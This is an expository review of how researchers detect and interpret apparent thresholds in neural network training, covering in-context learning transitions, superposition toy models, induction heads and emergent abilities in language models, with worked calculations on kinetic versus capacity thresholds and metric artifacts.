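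Copying appears only if the area under the curve of 2c against time reaches about N·√(2π)·e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the starting value of β. For N = 100 and β₀ near zero, this is about 250. Suppose c decays as ½·e^(−t/τ), where τ measures how long memorization takes. The total area is then τ, so the network learns to copy only if τ exceeds 250. Learning to copy takes a time of about 540 when τ is 300 and 850 when τ is 260, and it never happens when τ is 240.

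This kinetic threshold hardly moves with longer training. Stopping every run at a time of 1,000 would put it at τ = 255, and unlimited training would lower it only to 250. The slow learning near the threshold occurs only in a very narrow range, because c falls exponentially and the race soon ends.

The starting value β₀ explains the split between seeds. Raising it by 0.2 reduces the required area by 18%, which is enough to change the outcome in close cases. Averaging over seeds would hide the split and show a smooth rise in accuracy.

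Nguyen and Reddy tested whether capacity could be the cause by training the memorizing part alone. It could memorize 50,000 items, five times the threshold. The area under its curve grew as K^0.7, which implies that the threshold should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. In the full transformer, they measured an exponent of 1.41.

Learning to copy also slows memorization. Once the network has learned to copy, the gradient for memorization is multiplied by e^(−w), which makes memorization about 150 times slower when w is 5. Without weight decay, w keeps growing and copying lasts, but weight decay on the attention layer eventually makes copying fade. In the theory, w then follows the solution of w·e^w = c₃/λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay and c₃ measures the memorizing part's remaining error. As c₃/λ falls from 1,000 to 0.1, w falls from about 5.2 to 0.09. In the experiments, copying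 faded only when the weight decay was stronger on the attention layer than on the rest of the network.

### Two thresholds in the same network

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for both kinds of threshold in one two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences of up to 256 states from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. They drew K chains at random before training, and each training sequence came from one of them.

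Early in training, the network only counts how often each state has appeared. With few chains, it then starts to memorize them, recognizing each chain and recalling its table. With more chains, it abruptly starts to count which states have followed the current one, using a circuit called an induction head. This solution also works for chains outside the training set. At intermediate values of K, the network later switches from this solution to memorization.

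The lower threshold, at about 94 chains, separates networks that memorize directly from networks that find the general solution at some point. Gibson and colleagues counted the general solution as found if a measure of the induction head passed 0.45 within 10,000 steps. Of the 64 seeds at 94 chains, some formed the induction head early, and the rest still had not formed it after 50,000 steps, five times that limit.

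Two interventions show that this threshold is kinetic. In the first, Gibson and colleagues reduced the gradient for one component of the general circuit to a tenth of its usual size. The threshold roughly doubled, even though the network could still represent the same solutions and they trained it ten times longer to allow for the slower learning. In the second, they gave the network the identity of the chain that had produced each sequence, which sped up memorization and raised the threshold about tenfold.

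The first intervention is the cleaner test because the second, supplying the chain's identity, also makes the task easier. The estimates come from only four seeds, but a threshold set by capacity should not have moved when the gradient changed.

### Extrapolating the upper threshold

The upper threshold separates networks that eventually memorize from networks that keep the general solution indefinitely. No experiment can run indefinitely, so Gibson and colleagues measured how long the general solution lasted for different numbers of chains, K. They treated the general solution as lost when the training loss fell below the lowest loss possible without memorization. The time until this happened appeared to grow as (7,000 − K)^(−2), so they put the threshold at about 7,000 chains.

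By this formula, memorizing 6,000 chains takes (6,000/1,000)², or 36, times as long as memorizing 1,000, and memorizing 6,900 takes 3,600 times as long. The fit also includes a linear offset, so these ratios describe only the part of the time that diverges. The table ignores the offset and shows where an experimenter would place the boundary of lasting generalization after different amounts of training.

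| Training time (1 = time to memorize 1,000 chains) | Apparent boundary of lasting generalization |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 chains |
| 10 | 5,100 chains |
| 100 | 6,400 chains |
| 1,000 | 6,810 chains |
| Unlimited | 7,000 chains |

If training stopped soon after the general circuit formed, this boundary would appear to be near 94, about 75 times too low. Longer training raises the apparent boundary, whereas it lowered the apparent threshold in the two-weight network.

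The value of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and the predicted times depend heavily on it. If the true threshold were 8,000, memorizing 6,000 chains would take about 12 times as long as memorizing 1,000. If it were 6,500, it would take 121 times as long. Gibson and colleagues also estimated the threshold from the share of chains that the network memorizes, which falls linearly beyond about 256 chains and would reach zero at about 5,000. They consider the two estimates consistent, but the second also relies on extrapolation, including extrapolation of each network's training curve. Neither estimate rules out the possibility that memorization time grows very steeply with K but remains finite for every K.

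They say the upper threshold is "likely" due to limited capacity. Their evidence comes from a simplified network with only the memorizing circuit. Its threshold rose roughly exponentially with the size of the vector it uses to identify a chain, until that vector was large enough to hold the whole probability table. Removing a layer from the part that turns this vector into predictions lowered the threshold about tenfold. But these runs stopped after 400,000 steps, so some of the differences could reflect how fast each version learns.

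An experimenter could test the capacity explanation by training a network to memorize 1,000 chains, then slowly increasing the training set to 8,000. If the network's training loss at 8,000 were still lower than the general solution permits, and stayed lower during further training, a capacity limit at 7,000 would be wrong. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, since the network might only have needed a slower increase.

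### Does the general solution last in linear regression?

The same question is open for linear regression. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on up to 32,768 regression tasks. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then turned towards the memorizing predictor. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training, favouring the simpler solution early and the more accurate one later.

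Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turn this trade-off into a formula. They describe a network's output as a mixture of the two predictors, with a share p for the memorizing one:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = γ·t^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔC

Here t is the training time, ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔC is a penalty for its greater complexity. They estimate complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its penalty grows with K. Early in training the penalty dominates and p is close to 0, but later the first term can exceed the penalty. They fitted three constants (α, γ and one inside the penalty) to 11 training runs, and could then predict the networks' outputs on linear regression with an average R² of 0.97.

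The two predictors have equal shares at the time

t = (ΔC/(γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, doubling the penalty makes the switch come four times later, and so does halving the advantage in loss. Adding tasks increases the penalty and reduces the advantage, so the switching time grows faster than linearly in K. A short experiment would therefore show a threshold, but the formula gives a finite switching time for any number of tasks as long as memorization has some advantage. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the time could approach infinity when the two predictors become almost identical. The formula has no equivalent of the limit at 7,000 chains, because it makes complex solutions less likely but never impossible.

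Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only get closer to the general solution, ridge regression. In their runs of 100,000 steps with 256 or 512 tasks, networks moved closer to both the general and the memorizing predictor, but approached the memorizing one faster. A network can approach both because it starts far from both. Suppose the predictors are 1 unit apart and a network's distance falls from 0.5 to 0.4 for the general one and from 1.2 to 0.9 for the memorizing one. The network is closer to ridge regression than before, but the gap between the two distances has shrunk from 0.7 to 0.5.

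This weakens the conclusion of Raventós and colleagues without contradicting their measurements, which show a falling distance to ridge regression. It also doesn't show that their networks would eventually have memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues used shorter runs, and their networks with 256 or 512 tasks had not yet started moving away from the general solution when training ended. In some runs with a constant learning rate, progress toward memorization levelled off early. Lowering the learning rate during training sometimes removed this plateau, but small changes to the schedule brought it back. These plateaus could be slow learning or trapped states, so the long-run state is still uncertain.

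The general solution can also come first without a race between circuits. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) analyzes kernel regression, which combines fixed features and so can't form circuits. As the number of training sequences grows, kernel regression learns terms of the memorizing predictor in order of increasing degree. The terms up to degree three come close to ridge regression, and the later ones move the answer towards the nearest training task. In this account, the general solution is a partly learned version of the memorizing one, and enough data always leads to memorization. Transience alone is therefore not evidence for a race, which makes the interventions of Gibson and colleagues more important.

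Turnbull and Simon also substantially delayed memorization in transformers by making the distribution of tasks closer to a bell curve, while keeping the number of tasks the same. Two sets of 1,000 tasks can therefore lead to different results under the same training.

Some simplified theories leave out the competition. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) solved the training of a single linear attention layer exactly. Its loss is quadratic, so with weight decay it has one lowest point, which training reaches from any start. Such a model cannot have a kinetic threshold, but it can still learn slowly. Without weight decay, the slowest part of learning proceeds at a rate proportional to (1 − √(M/P))², by a standard result for random matrices, where M is the number of weights and P is the larger number of training sequences. It takes about 30 times as long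 with 1.21 sequences per weight as with 4. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention cannot represent the memorizing predictor for a fixed set of tasks, so such models cannot show the later loss of in-context learning.

### Is a kinetic threshold an artifact?

Many experimenters would test a threshold by checking whether it moves when training lasts longer. The threshold at 94 chains hardly moves, while the boundary of lasting generalization does, although that boundary may be the one with a true limit. The long-run state is the same on both sides of 94. The kinetic threshold separates only the paths to that state, since a network with 50 chains memorizes directly and one with 500 does so after a detour.

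The threshold an experimenter finds depends on what they measure. Gibson and colleagues located the lower threshold using the peak value of their induction-head measure during training, so they also counted networks that generalized only temporarily. Measuring performance at the end of training would instead give a threshold that starts near 94 and rises with the training budget.

Whether the kinetic threshold is an artifact therefore depends on the claim. It is a real property of a training recipe, since networks with the same architecture, optimizer and data distribution do not learn the general solution from far fewer than 94 chains, even with more steps. It is an artifact if the experimenter takes 94 chains as the minimum from which the network could learn the general solution, because changing the speed of one circuit moves the threshold. Lasting generalization may require 7,000 chains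 for these networks.

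## Abrupt changes in superposition and circuit formation

Researchers can sometimes find a threshold for a very small network without training it, by writing down the possible solutions and calculating which has the lowest loss. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, have done this for superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network that compresses n features into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then reconstructs them. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. For an input x, the output is

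x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is an adjustable bias. The loss is the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature. Without the ReLU, the best network stores the m most important features and drops the rest.

### Two features in one dimension

In the simplest case, two features share a single dimension. The first has importance 1 and the second, the "extra" feature, has importance I. The control parameters are I and the density p, the probability that a feature is active. Elhage and colleagues compared three solutions: W = [1, 0] stores only the first feature, W = [0, 1] stores only the extra one, and W = [1, −1] stores both in opposite directions.

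The last solution works well when features are rarely active together. If the input is (0.6, 0), the stored number is 0.6 and the output is (0.6, 0), because the ReLU changes the second output from −0.6 to 0. If the input is (0.6, 0.5), the stored number is only 0.1 and both outputs are too small by 0.5.

The losses follow from averaging over inputs. Dropping the extra feature and always guessing its mean costs I·(p/3 − p²/4). Storing both features, with zero bias, costs (1 + I)·p²/6, since errors occur only when both are active. For I = 0.1, the losses are:

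| Density p | Drop the extra feature | Store both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| 0.12 | 0.0036 | 0.0026 |
| 0.16 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| 0.30 | 0.0078 | 0.0165 |

Superposition gives a lower loss only below a density of 0.16. At that density, the slope of the lowest loss falls abruptly from 0.059 to 0.025, which is why Elhage and colleagues call the change first-order. The kink appears even with only two features, because the lower of two smooth curves can have a kink where they cross, whatever the size of the system.

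This calculation involves no training steps, so a limited training budget cannot distort it, but it does depend on which candidate solutions are compared. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four solutions and left out the one in which all three features share the space equally. If an omitted solution had a lower loss somewhere, the calculated boundary would be wrong there.

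### Diagrams read from trained networks

Elhage and colleagues also drew the diagram by training ten networks at each point, discarding the one with the highest loss and averaging the rest. The result resembles the calculated diagram, which is good evidence that training usually finds the best solution in this small case. But a diagram made this way shows the solutions that training reached, which may not be the ones with the lowest loss.

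In the two-feature network with I = 0.1, adding a little of the extra feature to the solution [1, 0] raises the loss whenever the density is above about 0.10, provided the biases start at their best values. The solution that drops the extra feature is therefore metastable at densities between 0.10 and 0.16, and longer training without noise would not get a network out of it.

Elhage and colleagues ran into this problem with five features in two dimensions. When all five are equally common, their directions form a pentagon. If one becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution drops it and arranges the other four as two opposite pairs. Gradient descent had trouble moving between the two arrangements and often ended in the worse one. They trained each network several times, kept the best result, and used the others to trace the loss of each arrangement on both sides of the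 transition. The point where the two loss curves cross locates the transition, even though many runs ended in the worse arrangement.

Keeping the best run works only if some run finds the best solution. If 1% of runs do, ten runs will all miss it about 90% of the time, but a thousand almost never will. Elhage and colleagues trained a thousand networks per setting to search this way in a related model with a ReLU in its hidden layer.

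### More data and more training

In the toy model, the loss also drops suddenly within a single training run, as features jump from one arrangement to another. Chen and colleagues compared these drops with jumps in the Bayesian posterior, using six features in two dimensions with exactly one feature active at a time. The main candidate arrangements are regular polygons. A pentagon stores five features and a hexagon stores all six.

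Their predictions come from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many different weights can compute the same function. The theory gives each region of weight space a free energy,

F ≈ nL + λ·ln(n) + c,

where n is now the number of training examples, L is the loss and c is roughly constant. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity. The posterior favours the region with the lowest F, so it accepts a higher loss in exchange for simplicity when data are scarce.

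The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. The hexagon is more complex because it fixes three numbers that the pentagon leaves free (two weights and a bias), and each adds one half to λ. With 100 examples, the hexagon's advantage from lower loss is about 2.1 and its extra complexity penalty is 6.9, so the pentagon is favored. With 1,000 examples, the advantage is 20.6 and the penalty is 10.4, so the hexagon is favored. The exact crossover also depends on constant terms, and Chen and colleagues predict it at about 600 examples. When they sampled the posterior directly, it occurred between 600 and 700.

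Chen and colleagues then trained networks by SGD on 1,000 examples for 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps. They started the runs near four-sided arrangements to make transitions easier to see. Loss plateaus matched the predicted arrangements, and some runs moved from four sides to five. But they never observed a move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon is more probable under the posterior at this data size. A high barrier may separate the two, or the move may be very unlikely at each step. Someone who looked for the 600-example transition by training networks this way could find pentagons both below and above 600 examples.

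Singular learning theory cannot predict how long such a move takes, because it has no variable for training time. Its n is the number of training examples, which stays at 1,000 even if a network trains on the same 1,000 examples for ten times as long. Chen and colleagues accept that a transition in the posterior need not occur during training. They hypothesize that a jump in the posterior underlies each sudden drop in loss. This could fail if a drop led to a state with both lower loss and lower complexity, because the posterior would then tend to prefer that state at every data size. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for most of the drops they saw and is inconclusive for two.

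### A convergence check on a larger model

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model with up to 65,536 features. Their main example has 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active on average. The control parameter is the width m. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with long vectors and one with vectors of almost zero length. The order parameter is the share of features the network represents, which grows with width until it reaches 100%.

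The mechanism is a trade-off between the fixed penalty for dropping a feature and the interference added by representing it. This interference shrinks as the network widens. For n features, of which E are active on average, the approximate theory predicts a critical width of E·ln(n/E). This is about 265 in the main example, and the trained networks represented every feature at widths of 350 and above. When Guo and colleagues varied E, the critical widths followed the predicted scaling well, which is evidence for the mechanism.

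They trained for 30,000 steps. In their example, the loss settled before step 20,000, and they report that training for up to 50,000 steps changed no result. This check rules out networks that were still improving quickly, and many papers on thresholds don't include one. But 50,000 steps is only 1.7 times the original length. In the two-weight network, that would remove 40% of the remaining distance between the apparent threshold and its limit. The example also has a width of 200, while the predicted critical width for its settings is about 320, so it doesn't test the region where slowing down is most likely.

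The representation can also keep changing after the loss has levelled off. By the paper's approximate formula, a network at the critical width that left out 1,000 of the 10,000 features would have a loss only 1% above the minimum. The share of features represented is therefore much better to track over time than the loss.

All the runs started with every feature vector at full length, so a network below the critical width had to shrink some of them. If shrinking is slow near the boundary, the measured critical width will be too low. Starting other runs with very short feature vectors would test this from the opposite side.

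Guo and colleagues also looked for the larger fluctuations that physicists expect near a continuous transition. Over ten seeds, the spread in the share of represented features grew only mildly below the transition, and the relative spread in the loss had no peak. This is only weak evidence against a transition, because their approximate formula does not require fluctuations to grow. In the formula, the best number of features to represent reaches its maximum, the total number of features, at the critical width, and the valley around it does not flatten. A crossover could also produce these results.

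Comparing models with different numbers of features would help more. Guo and colleagues did extrapolate to infinitely many features, but in a simplified model that forces all vectors to have the same length and so has no transition. They would need to check whether the bend at the critical width gets sharper in the original model as the number of features grows.

### Induction heads

Researchers usually find circuits in larger transformers by watching them form during training, since they cannot list every possible solution. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimates the learning coefficient λ throughout training and divides the run into stages at the turning points of the λ curve. A language model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then learned common longer phrases, and then formed an induction circuit.

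An induction circuit completes repeated patterns. If a text contains "The cat sat" and later "The cat", the circuit predicts "sat". The circuit needs two attention heads in different layers. One head gives each word information about the word before it. The other, the induction head, uses that information to find the word that followed the earlier "cat" and copies it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token of a text. In every model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared within a short window early in training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there.

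When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to shift when induction heads could form, the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning ability. This is strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but the evidence for large models is mainly correlational. *What needs to go right for an induction head* (2024) finds that in a simpler copying task, the loss also drops suddenly to almost zero when the induction circuit forms.

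These experiments explain what changes inside the network when the loss falls, but the window is a feature of the training curve. Only the number of layers acts as a control parameter, and one-layer models probably fail because of a capacity threshold, since one layer can do the task only if it is extremely wide.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the training settings and fitted a formula for the number of steps before induction heads start to form:

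steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

B is the number of texts per step and C is the length of each text in tokens (words or word fragments). Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

According to the formula, induction heads eventually start to form at every batch size, but stopping every run after the same number of tokens would create a false threshold. With texts of 1,024 tokens, induction heads start to form after about 46 million tokens when B is 16, and after about 407 million when B is 512. An experimenter who stopped every run at 100 million tokens would conclude that induction heads require batches of fewer than about 55 texts. With a billion tokens, the apparent limit would rise to about 2,100.

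Short texts may be different, since no induction heads formed within a billion tokens when texts had 16 tokens or fewer. For 16-token texts in batches of 16, the formula predicts that heads start to form at about 9 million tokens, roughly a hundredth of the length of the run. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortage of repeated word pairs. When they controlled the share of texts with such repetitions, heads formed at 40% but not at 30%. Heads also grew more slowly as repetition became rarer, so at 30% they could have been growing too slowly to form within the billion tokens used in every run. Longer runs at 30% and 35% would show whether heads form at those shares with more training.

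### Word statistics in a small language model

Hong and Hong tracked several word statistics over a 600-epoch run and found that they changed together between epochs 230 and 250. Around that time, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. They used one data set and five seeds, treated the training epoch as the control parameter, and did not vary the model size or training budget. The experiment therefore cannot test for a phase transition in the physicist's sense, and they leave finite-size scaling to future work.

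The change in Hong and Hong's main order parameter also has a simpler explanation. They divide the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct and incorrect words in each window, and divide the variance of each count by its mean. Early in training, this ratio is close to 1 for correct words and lower for incorrect ones, and later the two swap. Hong and Hong interpret the swap as a reorganization of the model's language. But if each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so any model that gradually learns to spell would show the same swap.

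This doesn't explain the brief spikes around epoch 240, but the way the model generates text might. By default, Hong and Hong choose the most probable next character. If there are only two candidate letters, a rise in the correct letter's probability from 49% to 51% switches the output completely. Sampling characters in proportion to their probabilities would show whether the spikes remain.

### Evidence for a phase boundary

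An interpretability paper should name a control parameter other than training time and specify which state a plot describes before calling a boundary in it a phase boundary. In Chen and colleagues' work with 1,000 examples, the posterior favours a hexagon but the SGD runs do not reach it, so a diagram of the posterior would differ from one of the trained networks.

If the diagram comes from trained networks, the paper should report the number of runs at each point, how they were selected, and the share that reached the lowest loss found. Where possible, it should plot the loss of each competing solution on both sides of the boundary, as Elhage and colleagues did for the pentagon. Runs near the boundary should start from both solutions and use training budgets that differ by at least a factor of ten. The paper should also plot the order parameter over time in these runs, because the loss can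 look settled while a tenth of the features are still missing.

If the paper claims a transition that sharpens with size, it also needs results for several system sizes. For Guo and colleagues' model, this means plotting the share of represented features and its susceptibility against the rescaled width for several numbers of features. For a new statistic such as Hong and Hong's ratio, the paper should first calculate how the statistic would change if the model improved smoothly.

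## Emergent abilities in language models

The best-known thresholds in deep learning come from comparing language models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent and described the change as a phase transition, meaning a dramatic change in behaviour that nobody would have predicted from smaller systems. Unlike the physicist's definition, this one involves no limit of infinite size or training time.

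| Task | First model to succeed | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, telling apart senses of a word | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Each point in Wei and colleagues' main plots is a separate model, with its training compute on the horizontal axis and its score on the vertical axis. Plots against the number of parameters looked similar, because compute grew roughly in proportion to model size in most model families. They did not plot scores against the amount of training data, because in many families models of every size were trained on the same amount.

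The tested models are far apart in training compute. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, and those that clearly beat guessing had used 3 to 5 × 10²³, so the threshold could lie anywhere within a factor of 30 to 50. A failure at one scale can easily look permanent. When GPT-3 failed at Word in Context, its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, but PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

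### The metric argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the thresholds at which abilities seem to emerge come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token right with independent probability p, and a k-token answer counts only when every token is right, the expected score is p^k. For five tokens, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the score from about 3% to 33%.

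The next table applies this to a hypothetical family of models whose loss per token falls to a third with each tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Chance of a correct token | Chance of a correct five-token answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 2.00 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 1 billion | 0.67 | 51% | 4% | 2.4 |
| 10 billion | 0.22 | 80% | 33% | 1.0 |
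| 100 billion | 0.07 | 93% | 69% | 0.4 |

The last column improves steadily, while the column before it starts near zero and then climbs. The smallest model would answer about one in 22,000 questions correctly on average, so it would score exactly zero on an ordinary test.

By the standards of finite-size scaling, this rise in score is a crossover, because longer answers shift the curve to larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. With 15-token answers, each model gets the score that a model a tenth of its size gets with five-token answers. At any answer length, the rise from 10% to 90% takes a 640-fold increase in model size. If a measured score rises much faster than the loss per token predicts, the metric alone cannot explain the rise.

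Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on long answers seemed to jump suddenly as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, performance improved smoothly. Using more test questions, they also found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

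They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities previously listed for it appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. Finally, they deliberately produced thresholds in image models. For example, a transformer's accuracy at classifying handwritten characters rose gradually with size, but the ability seemed to emerge when they gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

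These results show that the metric can create a threshold and did so for GPT-3's arithmetic. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Tasks that stay abrupt

Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved in small models while the usual scores stayed flat. They still considered the metric an incomplete explanation of emergence, partly because many of their examples were classification tasks, which do not require the model to produce a long string without error.

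A smooth metric can also improve even if the model gets no better at the skill being tested. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers, so lower is better. Consider a four-choice test on which each letter is correct equally often. A model that always assigns A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that assigns every letter 25% has a score of 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the right answer.

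*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to challenge one of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, in which an apparent threshold in the LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA model beat uniform guessing on those tasks. In their own models, the probability of the correct MMLU answer stayed at the guessing level, then began to rise at the same point as accuracy. All-or-nothing scoring therefore did not cause the bend, but a bend in a curve from a few models can still be a crossover.

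Another reply is that the all-or-nothing score is often what matters, since a program that fails its tests because of one wrong token is little use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may find the smooth metric only in hindsight, after the ability has appeared on the natural one. This is a good objection to using smooth metrics as a warning system, but it doesn't bear on whether the model's long-run state changes abruptly.

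### A size threshold depends on the number of tokens

The metric argument applies to models as they are when training ends, so it leaves open whether the models that failed would have succeeded with more training.

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Dividing the compute figures of Wei and colleagues by 6N gives about 295 billion tokens for both GPT-3 models in the table. The same calculation gives about 300 billion for the 7-billion- and 280-billion-parameter models in Gopher, another family they surveyed. A threshold in either family therefore describes how performance changes with N when D is fixed at about 300 billion, although performance depends on both.

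To see how much the choice of slice can matter, suppose the loss is

L = 1.7 + 0.35/n^0.3 + 0.35/d^0.3,

where n is the number of parameters in billions and d is the number of tokens in hundreds of billions. Suppose too that an ability appears when L falls below 2.1. The constants are invented, but the form is a common one for language models.

| Training tokens | Smallest model with the ability | Compute for that model |
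|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 660 billion parameters | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| 300 billion | 18 billion | 3.2 × 10²² |
| 1 trillion | 4.4 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| 10 trillion | 1.5 billion | 8.8 × 10²² |
| Unlimited | 0.64 billion | Unlimited |

An experimenter who trained every model on 300 billion tokens would put the threshold at 18 billion parameters. The limiting threshold is 0.64 billion parameters. This is a capacity threshold, since a smaller model's loss stays above 2.1 however long it trains. The experimenter's estimate is therefore 27 times too high for a claim about what a model of a given size can learn. The compute threshold also changes from row to row, so plotting against compute does not remove the problem.

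The survey contains one real comparison of this kind. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and Gopher has 280 billion, but both used similar amounts of training compute, so Chinchilla trained on about four times as many tokens. Both scored above chance on MMLU, though the published tests covered different subsets of the subjects. Wei and colleagues concluded that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data or training could lower it.

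### Ability against pretraining loss

Du and colleagues tested this with far better control, training more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. Three of the models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were trained on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens, respectively. They saved a checkpoint of each of these three about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 data sets.

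Scores on eight of the twelve data sets improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and math word problems in English and Chinese), scores for all three model sizes stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually. Du and colleagues found that the different sizes followed a single curve when they plotted scores against loss, but separate curves on most tasks when they plotted scores against compute.

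They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All of them, including the 6-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on the four hard data sets. In the 3-trillion-token run, a model of the same size improved on these tasks once its loss was low enough. Six billion parameters would therefore look like too few at 250 billion tokens but enough at 3 trillion. The two runs used different batch sizes and learning-rate schedules but drew on the same text, in which about 93% of the documents never repeated.

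A small model needs more tokens than a large one to reach a loss of 2.2. If the ability took a fixed number of extra steps to form, the small model would have had more time to form it and would score higher at the same loss. The models Du and colleagues trained showed no such difference and shared one curve. In published curves for the LLaMA family, however, the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse early in training than smaller models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that smoothing of the published curves could explain this, but a delay in forming the ability would have the same effect.

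Plotting an ability against loss does not show whether a threshold is a phase transition. Loss is an outcome of training, which the experimenter can change only through other variables, such as model size or the number of training tokens. A threshold at a loss of 2.2 does not show which model sizes can reach it. The value also applies only to this text and tokenizer, since another tokenizer splits the same text differently and changes the loss per token.

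### Small models trained on much more data

Developers later trained small models for much longer. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives about 1.8 trillion training tokens for Llama 2, 15.6 trillion for Llama 3 and 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has half a billion parameters. If it was trained on all 18 trillion tokens, its training used about 60 times as many tokens as GPT-3's and took 5.4 × 10²² operations, about a sixth of the compute used for the largest GPT-3. It can still answer MMLU questions, an ability Wei and colleagues first saw in GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters.

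The models in these comparisons differ in training data as well as training length. Qwen2.5's developers expanded their dataset with a focus on knowledge, code and mathematics, and MMLU tests knowledge and mathematics but not code. Similarly, Du and colleagues note that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU while using less compute, and they credit both more tokens and better filtering. Such cases show that an ability does not need 175 billion parameters, but not how far the threshold would have fallen if GPT-3's developers had simply trained their smaller models for longer on the same kind of text. The runs of Du and colleagues are better evidence on that question.

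### What changes between random seeds

Researchers usually train one large model per size, so each point on a plot of score against size comes from a single random seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained hundreds of small transformers at each size. For one task, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the 200 seeds split into a group that did well and a group that mostly failed, as seeds did near the thresholds for in-context learning.

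As the networks grew, the share of successful seeds rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successful seeds outnumbered unsuccessful ones. On a second task, counting, average accuracy fell over a range of widths because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

Training only one seed per model size can make a gradual rise in the chance of success look like a sudden jump. Suppose the chance that a training run succeeds is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four successive sizes. About 54% of experimenters who train one model at each size will see a single clean step from failure to success, which can fall in any of the three gaps between sizes. Another 39% will see a larger model fail after a smaller one succeeded. An experimenter who averages many seeds will see a straight rise from 20% to 80%, although hardly any individual network may score near the average.

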